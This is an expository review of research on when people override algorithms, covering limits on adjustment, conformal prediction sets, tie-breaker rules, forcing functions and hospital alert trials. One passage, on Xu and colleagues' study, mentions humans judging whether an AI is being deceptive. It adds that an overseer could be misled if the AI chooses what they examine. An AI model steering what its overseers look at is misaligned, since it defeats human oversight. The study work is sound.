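Letting people adjust a model's forecasts within narrow limits works better than banning adjustments when people can refuse to use the model, and makes little difference to accuracy when they can't. Doctors often can refuse, by clicking through alerts or not opening an optional tool. A ban may also make people less willing to use the model later. After the first round, 12% of those who had to use the model unchanged chose to keep using it that way, compared with 30% of those who had been free to adjust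 it. Part of that gap may have arisen because the first group had made no forecasts and so had never learned how bad their own were.

Limiting the number of overrides worked less well than limiting their size. In the airline task, people who could replace 10 of 20 forecasts readily accepted the model, but their errors were about as large as those of people who could change nothing. Those who accepted it moved the 10 forecasts they could change by an average of 4.2 ranks, nearly as much as the model's typical error. Pokharel and colleagues, who model a fixed budget of overrides, assume that people never use one by mistake, but these participants did. The same budget reduced errors in the lab version of the test-score task, so the result may depend on the task.

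A limit on how far people can adjust an algorithm's answer also works only if the answer comes in degrees, such as a dose or a risk score. It can't be applied to a judge's choice between releasing and detaining a defendant. When the answers are separate categories, the nearest equivalent may be to make people choose from a prediction set, a list of likely answers produced by the algorithm.

The main result has held up. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and offered them a model whose forecasts were off by about 80 bikes. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 50 bikes again made them more likely to use the model. Showing them charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Only 68 participants beat the model,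 and 67 of those had been able to see its forecasts. They may have spotted some of its mistakes, but someone whose 20 forecasts stay close to the model's will sometimes beat it by luck.

### When people prefer the algorithm

It would be wrong to conclude that people dislike algorithms in general. In the 2015 experiments, participants who hadn't seen the model perform mostly chose it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, looked at this situation directly, using a measure called weight on advice:

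weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

When people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they relied more on advice said to come from an algorithm than on the same advice said to come from other people. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. For example, moving 45% of the way from a first guess of 143 pounds toward advice of 163 gives a new guess of 152. The same preference appeared in predictions about pop songs and romantic attraction. Researchers in the field who tried to forecast the romance result expected the opposite.

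Even these people used the algorithm too little. In another of the experiments, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates and the human advice came from one person. Someone who wanted to be accurate should have moved almost all the way to the algorithm's figure, but participants gave its advice an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person's advice. People can therefore prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still rely on it too little, which is the problem friction is supposed to reduce.

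People's preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. In the airline task, with no information about past performance, Logg and colleagues found that 88% chose the algorithm over another participant but only 66% chose it over themselves. Anyone deciding whether to override an algorithm is also choosing between it and their own judgement. They also tested 70 American national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than lay people's. That result rests on three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong.

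People's willingness to use an algorithm seems to depend on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as how often it makes them. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman compared mistakes that even a novice can confidently recognise with equally large mistakes that are harder to spot. The blatant mistakes put people off more, both with a forecasting model and with a language model on reasoning problems. People reacted in much the same way to a person who made a blatant mistake. Two systems with the same measured accuracy could therefore have very different override rates if one of them makes blatant mistakes. A hospital that responded by making that system harder to override would make it harder for staff to correct the errors they can most easily see.

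Two meta-analyses from 2025 find that people's reactions depend heavily on the setting. One, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, finds that people favor AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to the individual. Medical decisions will often fail the second condition, since patients tend to think their own case is unusual. The other, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), pooled 440 results on consumers and found a mild aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the subject area and the label researchers gave the AI.

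Labels can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. In five paid studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people made more use of algorithms described as "learning". This fits the 2015 experiments, where participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. If a word on the screen can raise or lower acceptance, a high override rate may reflect how a hospital introduced the software more than the software's errors.

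### Asking forecasters for a request or a reason

Businesses have long faced the override problem in sales forecasting, where software predicts next month's sales from past sales and staff can change the figure. Sometimes they have an excellent reason, such as a promotion missing from the software's data, but sometimes they change the figure only because it looks wrong to them. Fildes and Goodwin reported in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that staff at four companies made too many of these changes.

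*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) reports an experiment on two mild obstacles to changing a statistical forecast. In one, the statistical forecast is the default and the forecaster has to ask explicitly to change it. In the other, the forecaster has to record a reason for the change. The experiment built on earlier findings that people needlessly change reliable forecasts and ignore statistical forecasts that would be an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

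These frictions are better suited to the first problem, since having to ask may stop someone from fiddling with the figure for an ordinary month. But a forecaster who knows about a promotion can type "promotion" into the box without knowing how many extra sales to add. A rule that reduced the number of changes might also prevent the ones for promotion months, when the software's forecast most needs correcting.

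Limits on adjustment can fail as well. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) describes software that judged whether people were lying about their plans for the following week. The software alone was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule it, accuracy fell to about chance, and letting them adjust its judgements only within limits didn't improve accuracy either. People generally do little better than chance at spotting lies, so they probably had almost no ability to tell the software's good advice from bad. Limiting their adjustments can reduce the harm this causes, but it doesn't make them better at judging the advice.

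### Rejecting an AI when it is most confident

One study gives reason to doubt that an AI's displayed confidence can set the burden of proof, making people hesitate most to overrule the AI when its confidence is highest. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (December 2025) had 373 people read accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, some true and some containing lies. Each account came with a verdict, supposedly from an AI, on a scale from −50 (surely a lie) to +50 (surely true). The researchers had actually constructed the verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Participants gave their own answers on the same scale.

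When the AI's verdict was "lie", people's answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's, but when its verdict was "true", they were only 5 points closer to "lie". People stayed closer to the AI they knew to be more accurate. But the more confident a "lie" verdict was, the further they moved from it.

The scale accounts for some of that, because the participant's slider started at zero. Someone who barely moved it would end up about 5 points from a hesitant verdict and 45 points from a confident one. The starting point can't explain the whole pattern, because it applies equally to verdicts of "true", and departures from those didn't grow with the AI's confidence. The pattern also wasn't equally strong for both AIs. For the accurate one, with both kinds of verdict taken together, confidence made no reliable difference to how far people departed. Many of the departures also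 weren't overrides, since someone who answers −10 when the AI says −45 still thinks the account is a lie.

People did make the accurate AI's judgements worse, though. Loconte and colleagues measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen true account would score higher than a randomly chosen false one. That chance was 0.90 for the accurate AI alone and 0.76 for the people who saw its verdicts. For the inaccurate AI, the figures were 0.54 and 0.57, too close to tell apart.

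Reluctance to call people liars can't explain the whole drop from 0.90. People might reasonably want strong evidence before risking a false accusation, but if everyone had shifted every answer the same distance toward "true", the order of the accounts would have stayed the same, and so would the 0.90. Differences in how far individuals leaned toward "true" could account for part of the drop. The rest must come from people disbelieving the AI in the wrong cases. These participants made little use of the AI's confidence, so it did little to help them decide when to trust it.

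### Students and online workers as stand-ins for doctors and judges

Nearly all of these participants were students or online workers with little at stake. Loconte and colleagues paid everyone £1.80, whether or not their answers were right. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described the parts of their pay, 41 mentioned only a basic fee. Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. A doctor might check the AI's answer more carefully than someone earning £1.80, or might follow it because wrongly overriding it would be hard to defend.

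A bigger problem is that participants in the Dietvorst experiments had only the facts about each student or state that the model used, and they used them less well, so almost anything that kept them close to the model was bound to improve their accuracy. Doctors and judges may know things a model doesn't, because a doctor can examine the patient and a judge hears from the defendant. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't. If a sales forecast is 40% too low because it leaves out a promotion, a forecaster who can adjust it by only 2% might feel better about it, but the shop will still run out of stock.

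The algorithms were also simpler than today's. Most produced a single number, whereas a language model can argue for its answer, and a good argument might persuade people or give them something to find fault with. The finding about blatant mistakes extends to language models, so at least some of the aversion probably applies to them too. The appreciation results are harder to apply at work because they come from people who had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, while a doctor who has used the same alert system for five years has seen it make hundreds.

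## Laboratory experiments that restrict choices or bring in a tie-breaker

When the answer is a category, such as a diagnosis, software can limit people's choices to a prediction set, which is a short list of possible answers. Some designs let people pick an answer that isn't on the list, and researchers have tested whether this helps.

### How software builds a prediction set

The usual method is conformal prediction. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed using it to give experts a list they must choose from. The method needs a classifier, which is a model that gives each possible answer a probability, and a calibration set of cases whose true answers the designer knows. Suppose the task is to name what a photo shows, and there are nine calibration photos.

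1. For each photo, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer from 1. This score is near 0 if the classifier was right and sure of it, and near 1 if it was badly wrong. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90.
2. Choose the error parameter, α, which is the share of cases where the list may leave out the true answer. Here it is 20%.
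3. Add one to the number of calibration photos, multiply by 1 − α and round up. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-smallest score, 0.60, is the cut-off.
4. For a new photo, list every answer that would score 0.60 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 40%.

If the classifier gives a new photo a 45% chance of being a dog, 41% a cat and 11% a bear, the list is "dog, cat". Lowering α to 10% moves the cut-off to 0.90, so any answer with a probability of at least 10% is included and "bear" joins the list. If the classifier is 97% sure that a photo shows a truck, the list is just "truck" at either setting. Raising α to 50% moves the cut-off to 0.15, so an answer needs a probability of at least 85% and the list for the animal photo is empty.

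The method works because the new photo's true answer also has a score, though it is still unknown. If the new photo is of the same kind as the calibration photos, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. Eight of those places are within the cut-off, so the list contains the true answer 80% of the time. With m calibration cases, this chance is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). A poor classifier produces longer lists, but α still caps how often they leave out the true answer.

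The cap holds only on average. With nine calibration photos, the true rate at which a particular system's list contains the truth would typically be about 12 percentage points away from 80%, and with 120 photos it would be less than 4 points away. An overall rate of 80% could also mean 84% in 900 familiar cases and only 44% in 100 unfamiliar ones. If a hospital starts seeing a new kind of patient, the guarantee no longer applies.

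### Strict and lenient choice

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested such lists on 2,751 online participants, who made 194,407 predictions. The participants sorted 1,200 distorted photos into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. In the strict version, they had to choose from the list. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let them pick any category.

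People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8%. Across the whole range of competitive values of α, people were more accurate when they couldn't override the list (the strict version) than when they could (the lenient version).

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people see 1,000 photos and the list omits the true answer for 100 of them. People who are free to answer outside the list get 30 of those 100 right. But they also answer outside it on 60 of the other 900 photos, which is always a mistake. If they had to choose from the list, they would get 45 of those 60 right, because choosing from a short list is easier. The strict rule therefore produces 15 more right answers, losing 30 and gaining 45.

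In the experiment, too, lenient participants rarely found the right answer when the list lacked it. This always happened on fewer photos than the opposite case, where the list contained the right answer and the person got it wrong. Some of those errors were wrong choices from the list, which a strict rule can't prevent, so the comparison exaggerates the strict version's advantage. But participants were more accurate under the strict version, which shows that it did help on balance.

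If α is tiny, the list contains all 16 categories, so people are effectively working alone. If α is large, many lists are empty, and the researchers let people choose freely in those cases. Accuracy returns to about 76% at both extremes and is highest somewhere in between.

To find the best setting quickly, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assumed that anyone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it, so one answer gives information about many settings. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, but on average people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy photos. When the researchers scrambled the data to break the pattern for every photo, one version of their method still found a setting whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best.

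The length of the list also seems to help by showing how unsure the model is. In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that were equally likely to contain the correct answer. But a list doesn't show how probable each option is. With the 40% cut-off, "dog, cat" could mean 58% dog and 41% cat or the reverse. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue more generally that it is unclear how a guarantee about the list relates to the goals of the person choosing from it.

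Restricting choices has also worked for a series of linked decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. An AI scored every possible move, and the software blocked moves that scored too far below the best one. A single number set the cutoff, so the designers could allow every move, only the AI's move, or anything in between. Players with restricted moves did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI. These comparisons don't show whether advice that players could ignore would have worked as well.

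The participants in the photo experiment were also not experts, and they saw the same photo as the classifier. A doctor who has examined the patient may have better reasons to choose an answer outside the list, so the "Other" option might be worth keeping in that case.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

A strict list prevents the person from choosing any answer it leaves out. If it omits the true answer in 10% of cases, the person will be wrong in all of those, however skilled they are, so the joint error rate can't fall below 10%.

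Some of those errors will be on cases that the person would have got right alone. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm. Suppose the list would leave out the right answer for 100 of 1,000 photos, and people working alone get 50 of those 100 right. Introducing the list would then harm at least 50 cases, or 5% of the total. A hospital could calculate this from doctors' unaided answers before installing the system.

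The harm is exactly 5% if a list that contains the truth never turns a right answer into a wrong one. That assumption can't be tested for individuals. A weaker assumption, that such lists help on average, can be tested, but it allows the harm to be as high as 24%. Among the photos whose lists contain the truth, people working alone would get 190 wrong. If the lists fixed all 190, they could also cause up to 190 new mistakes without lowering average accuracy. In data from two studies, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm, so a hospital may not choose the most accurate setting.

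The strict list may also do harm in the cases where a mistake is most serious. In the earlier example, a 20% error parameter kept "bear" off the list, although the classifier gave it an 11% chance. Suppose that "bear" were a heart attack, and that missing one were nine times as bad as a false alarm. An 11% chance would then be enough to act on, but the expert would not be allowed to choose it. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues accept that an expert may need to be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

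Conformal lists don't always make the expert as accurate as possible either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, whose chances are 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert can perfectly tell the second from the third but often confuses both with the first. The best list contains only the second and third answers, which makes the expert right 60% of the time. A conformal list always adds the most likely answers first, so the best it can offer here is all three, which gives an accuracy of 49%. But the better list leaves out the most likely answer, so if the answers were diagnoses, every patient with that condition would be misdiagnosed.

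### A second human who hasn't seen the AI's answer

A hospital could bring in a second person instead of restricting the first person's choices. Berger and colleagues studied a rule much like the second opinion that Kempt and Nagel proposed. A human and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

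In theory this can work very well. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right 90% of the time, the human is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 260 cases, of which the AI gets 180 right and the human gets 80 right. A tie-breaker who is also right 80% of the time would correctly side with the AI on 144 cases and with the first human on 64, leaving 52 errors. The human and the AI both get another 20 cases wrong, so the total would be 72 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone.

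Real errors aren't independent, so the tie-breaker's advantage is smaller. Berger and colleagues used over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as spotting lesions during a colonoscopy and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. Across the ten datasets, the tie-breaker rule was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who saw the AI's advice and then decided for themselves. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points.

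The table shows what happened in the 34 of every 100 cases in which the first human and the AI disagreed. The last column follows from the other figures, and the bottom two rows are for comparison.

| Who decides the disputed cases | Right when only the AI was right (21 cases) | Right when only the first human was right (13 cases) | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
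| Second human, without seeing it | 71% | 47% | 21 |
| Always the AI | 100% | 0% | 21 |
| Always the first human | 0% | 100% | 13 |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. They adopted correct opposing advice only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. They were much better than tie-breakers at rejecting wrong advice, by 80% to 47%, but wrong advice was less common. The tie-breaker rule therefore gets about 3.5 more cases right per 100, which is roughly in line with the measured gain. (The percentages are rounded averages from a separate calculation.)

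Judging by these averages, tie-breakers were also hardly better than people with advice at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, was about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for people with advice. The main difference is that tie-breakers sided with the AI more often. Friction that made the first human accept advice as often as tie-breakers did might achieve nearly the same accuracy without a second human. Always following the AI might too, since it gets as many disputed cases right on average as tie-breakers do. In some datasets the tie-breaker rule beat the AI alone, but in others it only narrowed the AI's lead. The case for a tie-breaker may therefore rest partly on wanting a human to be accountable for the decision, which Berger and colleagues also stress.

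The gain depends on how often the AI is right. When the AI was right, the rule beat ordinary advice by 10.4 percentage points, and when the AI was wrong, the rule did 11.9 points worse. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If both effects stayed the same, the rule would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

But a tie-breaker doesn't always help, even when the AI is very accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the AI was right 90% of the time, but in the disputed cases it was right 40 times and the doctor 50 times. At the rates in the table, a tie-breaker would gain about 15 right answers and lose about 17, so the hospital would do slightly better by giving the doctor the AI's advice instead.

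The researchers simulated the tie-breaker rule by pairing people who had already judged the same cases without AI, so nobody in the study served as a tie-breaker. Real tie-breakers would know that every case they saw was disputed, which might make them more careful. They might also guess which answer came from the AI or from a senior colleague, and then their judgement would no longer be independent.

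The rule also adds work, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, depending on the dataset. At the average of about a third, a hospital with 1,000 cases would need about 330 extra judgements to avoid about 45 errors, or roughly seven per error avoided.

The benefit depends on who does this extra work. In five datasets that allowed the comparison, weak performers gained 17 points over ordinary advice when their tie-breaker was a strong performer, and strong performers gained 5.6. With a weak tie-breaker, everyone did slightly worse than with ordinary advice. A hospital should therefore probably give disputed cases to its strongest performers.

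The rule usually did better than AI advice even when the advice was explained. It did better in 11 of 16 such comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker who is nearly guessing adds little, and people would have done better there by accepting more of the AI's advice.

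### Checking the AI where it is least sure

People who oversee AI systems can't check everything, so it seems natural to send them the cases where the AI is least confident. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They compared over 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,886 questions about general knowledge, long documents, and whether someone, often an AI, was being deceptive.

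After dropping a set of questions that were too easy for the AI, the researchers tested different ways of combining answers on 952 questions. The AI got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of the humans got 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by their confidence got 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone, which could easily be chance. Humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence didn't reliably identify them. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

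The researchers also separately analyzed 122 questions where the AI was least confident. The AI got 37.7% of them right, compared with 28.4% for unaided humans, so handing these questions to a human would have added errors. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy to 38.3%, which is better than the AI by less than one question.

Seeing the two suggestions raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's answer was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. So people were mostly adopting correct answers rather than catching mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have a human check. The two suggestions resemble a lenient prediction set with a fixed length, so they don't show when the AI gives similar probabilities to more than two answers. People also tended to fix on the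 first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller parts and giving people the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with questions about long documents but not with detecting deception. In one kind of task, people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. The model split up the topic, such as gardening advice, and none of the resulting questions were about whether the AI was being deceptive. Someone overseeing an AI could have the same problem if the AI chooses what they look at.

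In one test, humans were slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% to 81.7%), and they caught manipulation of people while the AI caught technical threats. The participants weren't experts, so specialists might contribute more. But AI models stronger than GPT-5-mini are now available, and they may make fewer mistakes for humans to catch.

### Agreement and conflict within the AI's advice

Conflict between different parts of the AI's advice may also be a warning sign. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw photos, specifications and an AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two other AI verdicts, one based only on the photos and one only on the specifications.

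When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. People overrode wrong advice 46.2% of the time without the separate verdicts and 46.7% with them. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them made people trust the advice more. They followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%).

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. It was therefore reasonable for participants to ignore conflict, but they had no good reason to be reassured by agreement. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. In a real system, conflict might well predict errors, and people might learn to use it if they got feedback on which answers were wrong, which these participants did not.

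More trust still improved accuracy in this experiment, because people were overriding too much. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, a total of 30.5%, so about two in three overrides were mistakes. Accuracy ranged from 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% for those who saw all three verdicts with explanations. Always following the AI would have scored 75%. Making overrides harder should help under these conditions, unless it mostly deters overrides of wrong advice.

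### Friction on accepting the AI's answer

Designs called cognitive forcing functions can also slow people down before they accept the AI's answer. For example, a person may have to decide before seeing the answer, or explain why it might be wrong. These designs are meant to reduce over-reliance, but they may also lead people to reject good advice.

According to a review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions. But three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may be the most likely to accept an answer without reading it.

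*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment where having to consider why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance. But the most effective designs were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can make people perform worse. A hospital might therefore get better results by making the AI's answer easier to check. In five experiments with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

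A fall in over-reliance doesn't by itself mean fewer errors. The extra click that Collins and colleagues tested, for example, hardly changed people's accuracy.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured both kinds of error in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems, then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9%.

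These players were far more willing to change their minds than the people in the ten datasets, who adopted correct opposing advice only 34% of the time. One reason may be that trivia players often know when they're unsure. In about half the cases they had no answer or weren't confident in it, and they then took an AI's suggestion 96.3% of the time. A doctor who has written down a diagnosis may be less willing to change it.

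Every team had to answer first, so the tournament doesn't show whether answering first reduced errors. Committing to an answer could still backfire. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. As with the used cars, people treated agreement as proof. A hospital that makes doctors decide first might therefore see more under-reliance whenever the software repeats a doctor's mistake.

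On other questions, the AI systems could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI, which is like overriding all of its future answers. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But 73% of the time, teams muted an AI later than was ideal, often after it had lost them points. The ideal timing assumes knowing in advance which questions the AI will get wrong, which no team could know.

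## Randomised trials in hospitals and courts

Researchers have also run randomised trials with doctors and judges at work. Most of these trials varied whether people got the machine's advice. Few varied how hard the advice was to reject, but two trials at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals did.

### A mild obstacle and a severe one

Both trials began in August 2006, each with nearly 2,000 clinicians, and both concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Common anti-inflammatory painkillers increase the risk of bleeding. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, compared two warnings against prescribing these painkillers with warfarin. Half of the clinicians saw an ordinary message box. The other half had to respond to the alert with a "reason for override",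 according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov.

Requiring clinicians to respond to the alert made no detectable difference. The researchers counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician didn't reorder the drug that had set off the alert. This happened after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22% higher with the alert that required a response, but they could plausibly have been anywhere from 31% lower to more than twice as high, so the alert may have had a modest benefit that the trial didn't detect.

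The other trial concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe a window that blocked the order and told the doctor that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, the doctor had to phone the pharmacy. The one exception was for patients who needed the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Doctors could enter that reason on the screen, but did so only seven times. The researchers called this type of alert a "nearly hard stop".

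| | Warfarin and an anti-inflammatory | Warfarin and the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| What the stricter alert required | A reason | A call to the pharmacy, with one exception |
| What the comparison group got | A passive message | A pharmacist's phone call |
| Desired responses, stricter alert | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57.2%) |
| Desired responses, comparison group | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |

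The contrast suggests that a large obstacle changes what doctors do and a small one may not, but the drugs and comparison groups also differed, so the comparison isn't clean. The effect of the near-hard stop also began to weaken. Desired responses were most common in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

The hospital's ethics board at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that the comparison group would be worse off. After six months, the board stopped the trial early because the alert had interfered with four patients' treatment. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection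 or clot that the delays could have caused.

Strom told Reuters Health that the doctors had probably got distracted and never made the call (*Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, International Business Times). If so, having to phone stopped doctors because they were busy, whether or not they were right about the patient.

### Why compliance was the wrong measure

The near-hard stop more than quadrupled the share of desired responses, yet the ethics board judged it too dangerous to continue. This was possible because the main measure counted a response as desired if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes, whether or not the patient needed it. A doctor who forgot the order therefore counted as a success, as did one who reconsidered and chose a safer drug. Even a case in which a patient waited three days for a needed antibiotic would have counted as a success.

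The measure could also count good decisions as failures. The alert told doctors prescribing warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, and the warfarin order would then go through. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that 78 of the 83 undesired responses to the near-hard stop were repeat orders for warfarin. Some of those doctors may have stopped the antibiotic as instructed. In the comparison group, if a pharmacist phoned half an hour later and got the prescription changed, the change apparently came too late to count. So the gap between 13.5% and 57.2% may exaggerate how many patients avoided the combination.

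A rough calculation shows what the trial would have needed to measure. At the comparison group's rate, doctors would have dropped about 26 of the 194 blocked orders. They dropped 111, so the near-hard stop deterred about 85 more. If four of those were needed treatments and the other 81 were dangerous combinations, the alert would have done more harm than good only if a delay was over 20 times as bad as a dangerous combination.

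But nobody established that the other 81 orders were mistakes. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out whether the benefits outweighed the harms would have required reviewing the records of patients who did get both drugs to see how many had problems. David Bates argued in an editorial published with the trial that, for the patients whose antibiotic was delayed, going without the best treatment was riskier than taking both drugs.

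The rule behind the alert was also a good one. In a Penn Medicine news release, Strom called this interaction one of the "very, very few" that research has shown to matter. Even so, about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals were still getting both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A doctor who insists on that order is almost certainly wrong, so blocking it would do very little harm.

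Research on alerts often has the same problem. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Those 58 include the near-hard stop, because it changed prescribing. Only 13 of the 69 studies were randomised trials, and 10 of those did not report patient outcomes. The randomised trials also found better prescribing less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56), most of which compared the same hospital before and after it introduced an alert.

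Studies that followed patients have shown no clear benefit from drug interaction alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired prescribing, but the odds of a harmful interaction fell by only 14%, which could easily be chance. Harmful interactions may be too rare for eight studies to detect a real reduction. Doctors may also have been changing prescriptions that wouldn't have hurt anyone.

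### A reason that colleagues can read

One trial of a reason requirement had a much better result. It concerned antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which viruses usually cause and antibiotics don't cure. The plan, which Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) set out in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, was to test three ways of discouraging these prescriptions in American primary care, separately and in combination:

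- **Accountable justification.** A clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses saw a short summary of the guideline and had to type a reason. The alert warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would say "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
- **Suggested alternatives.** The software offered a list of other treatments and asked for no reason.
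- **Peer comparison.** Clinicians got regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. Anyone outside the top group read "You are not a top performer" in the subject line.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues reported the results in 2016, from 47 practices with 248 clinicians. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% in practices with the justification alert, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. The control practices may have improved because every clinician had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew about the study. The alert therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 18-point drop in the practices that used it.

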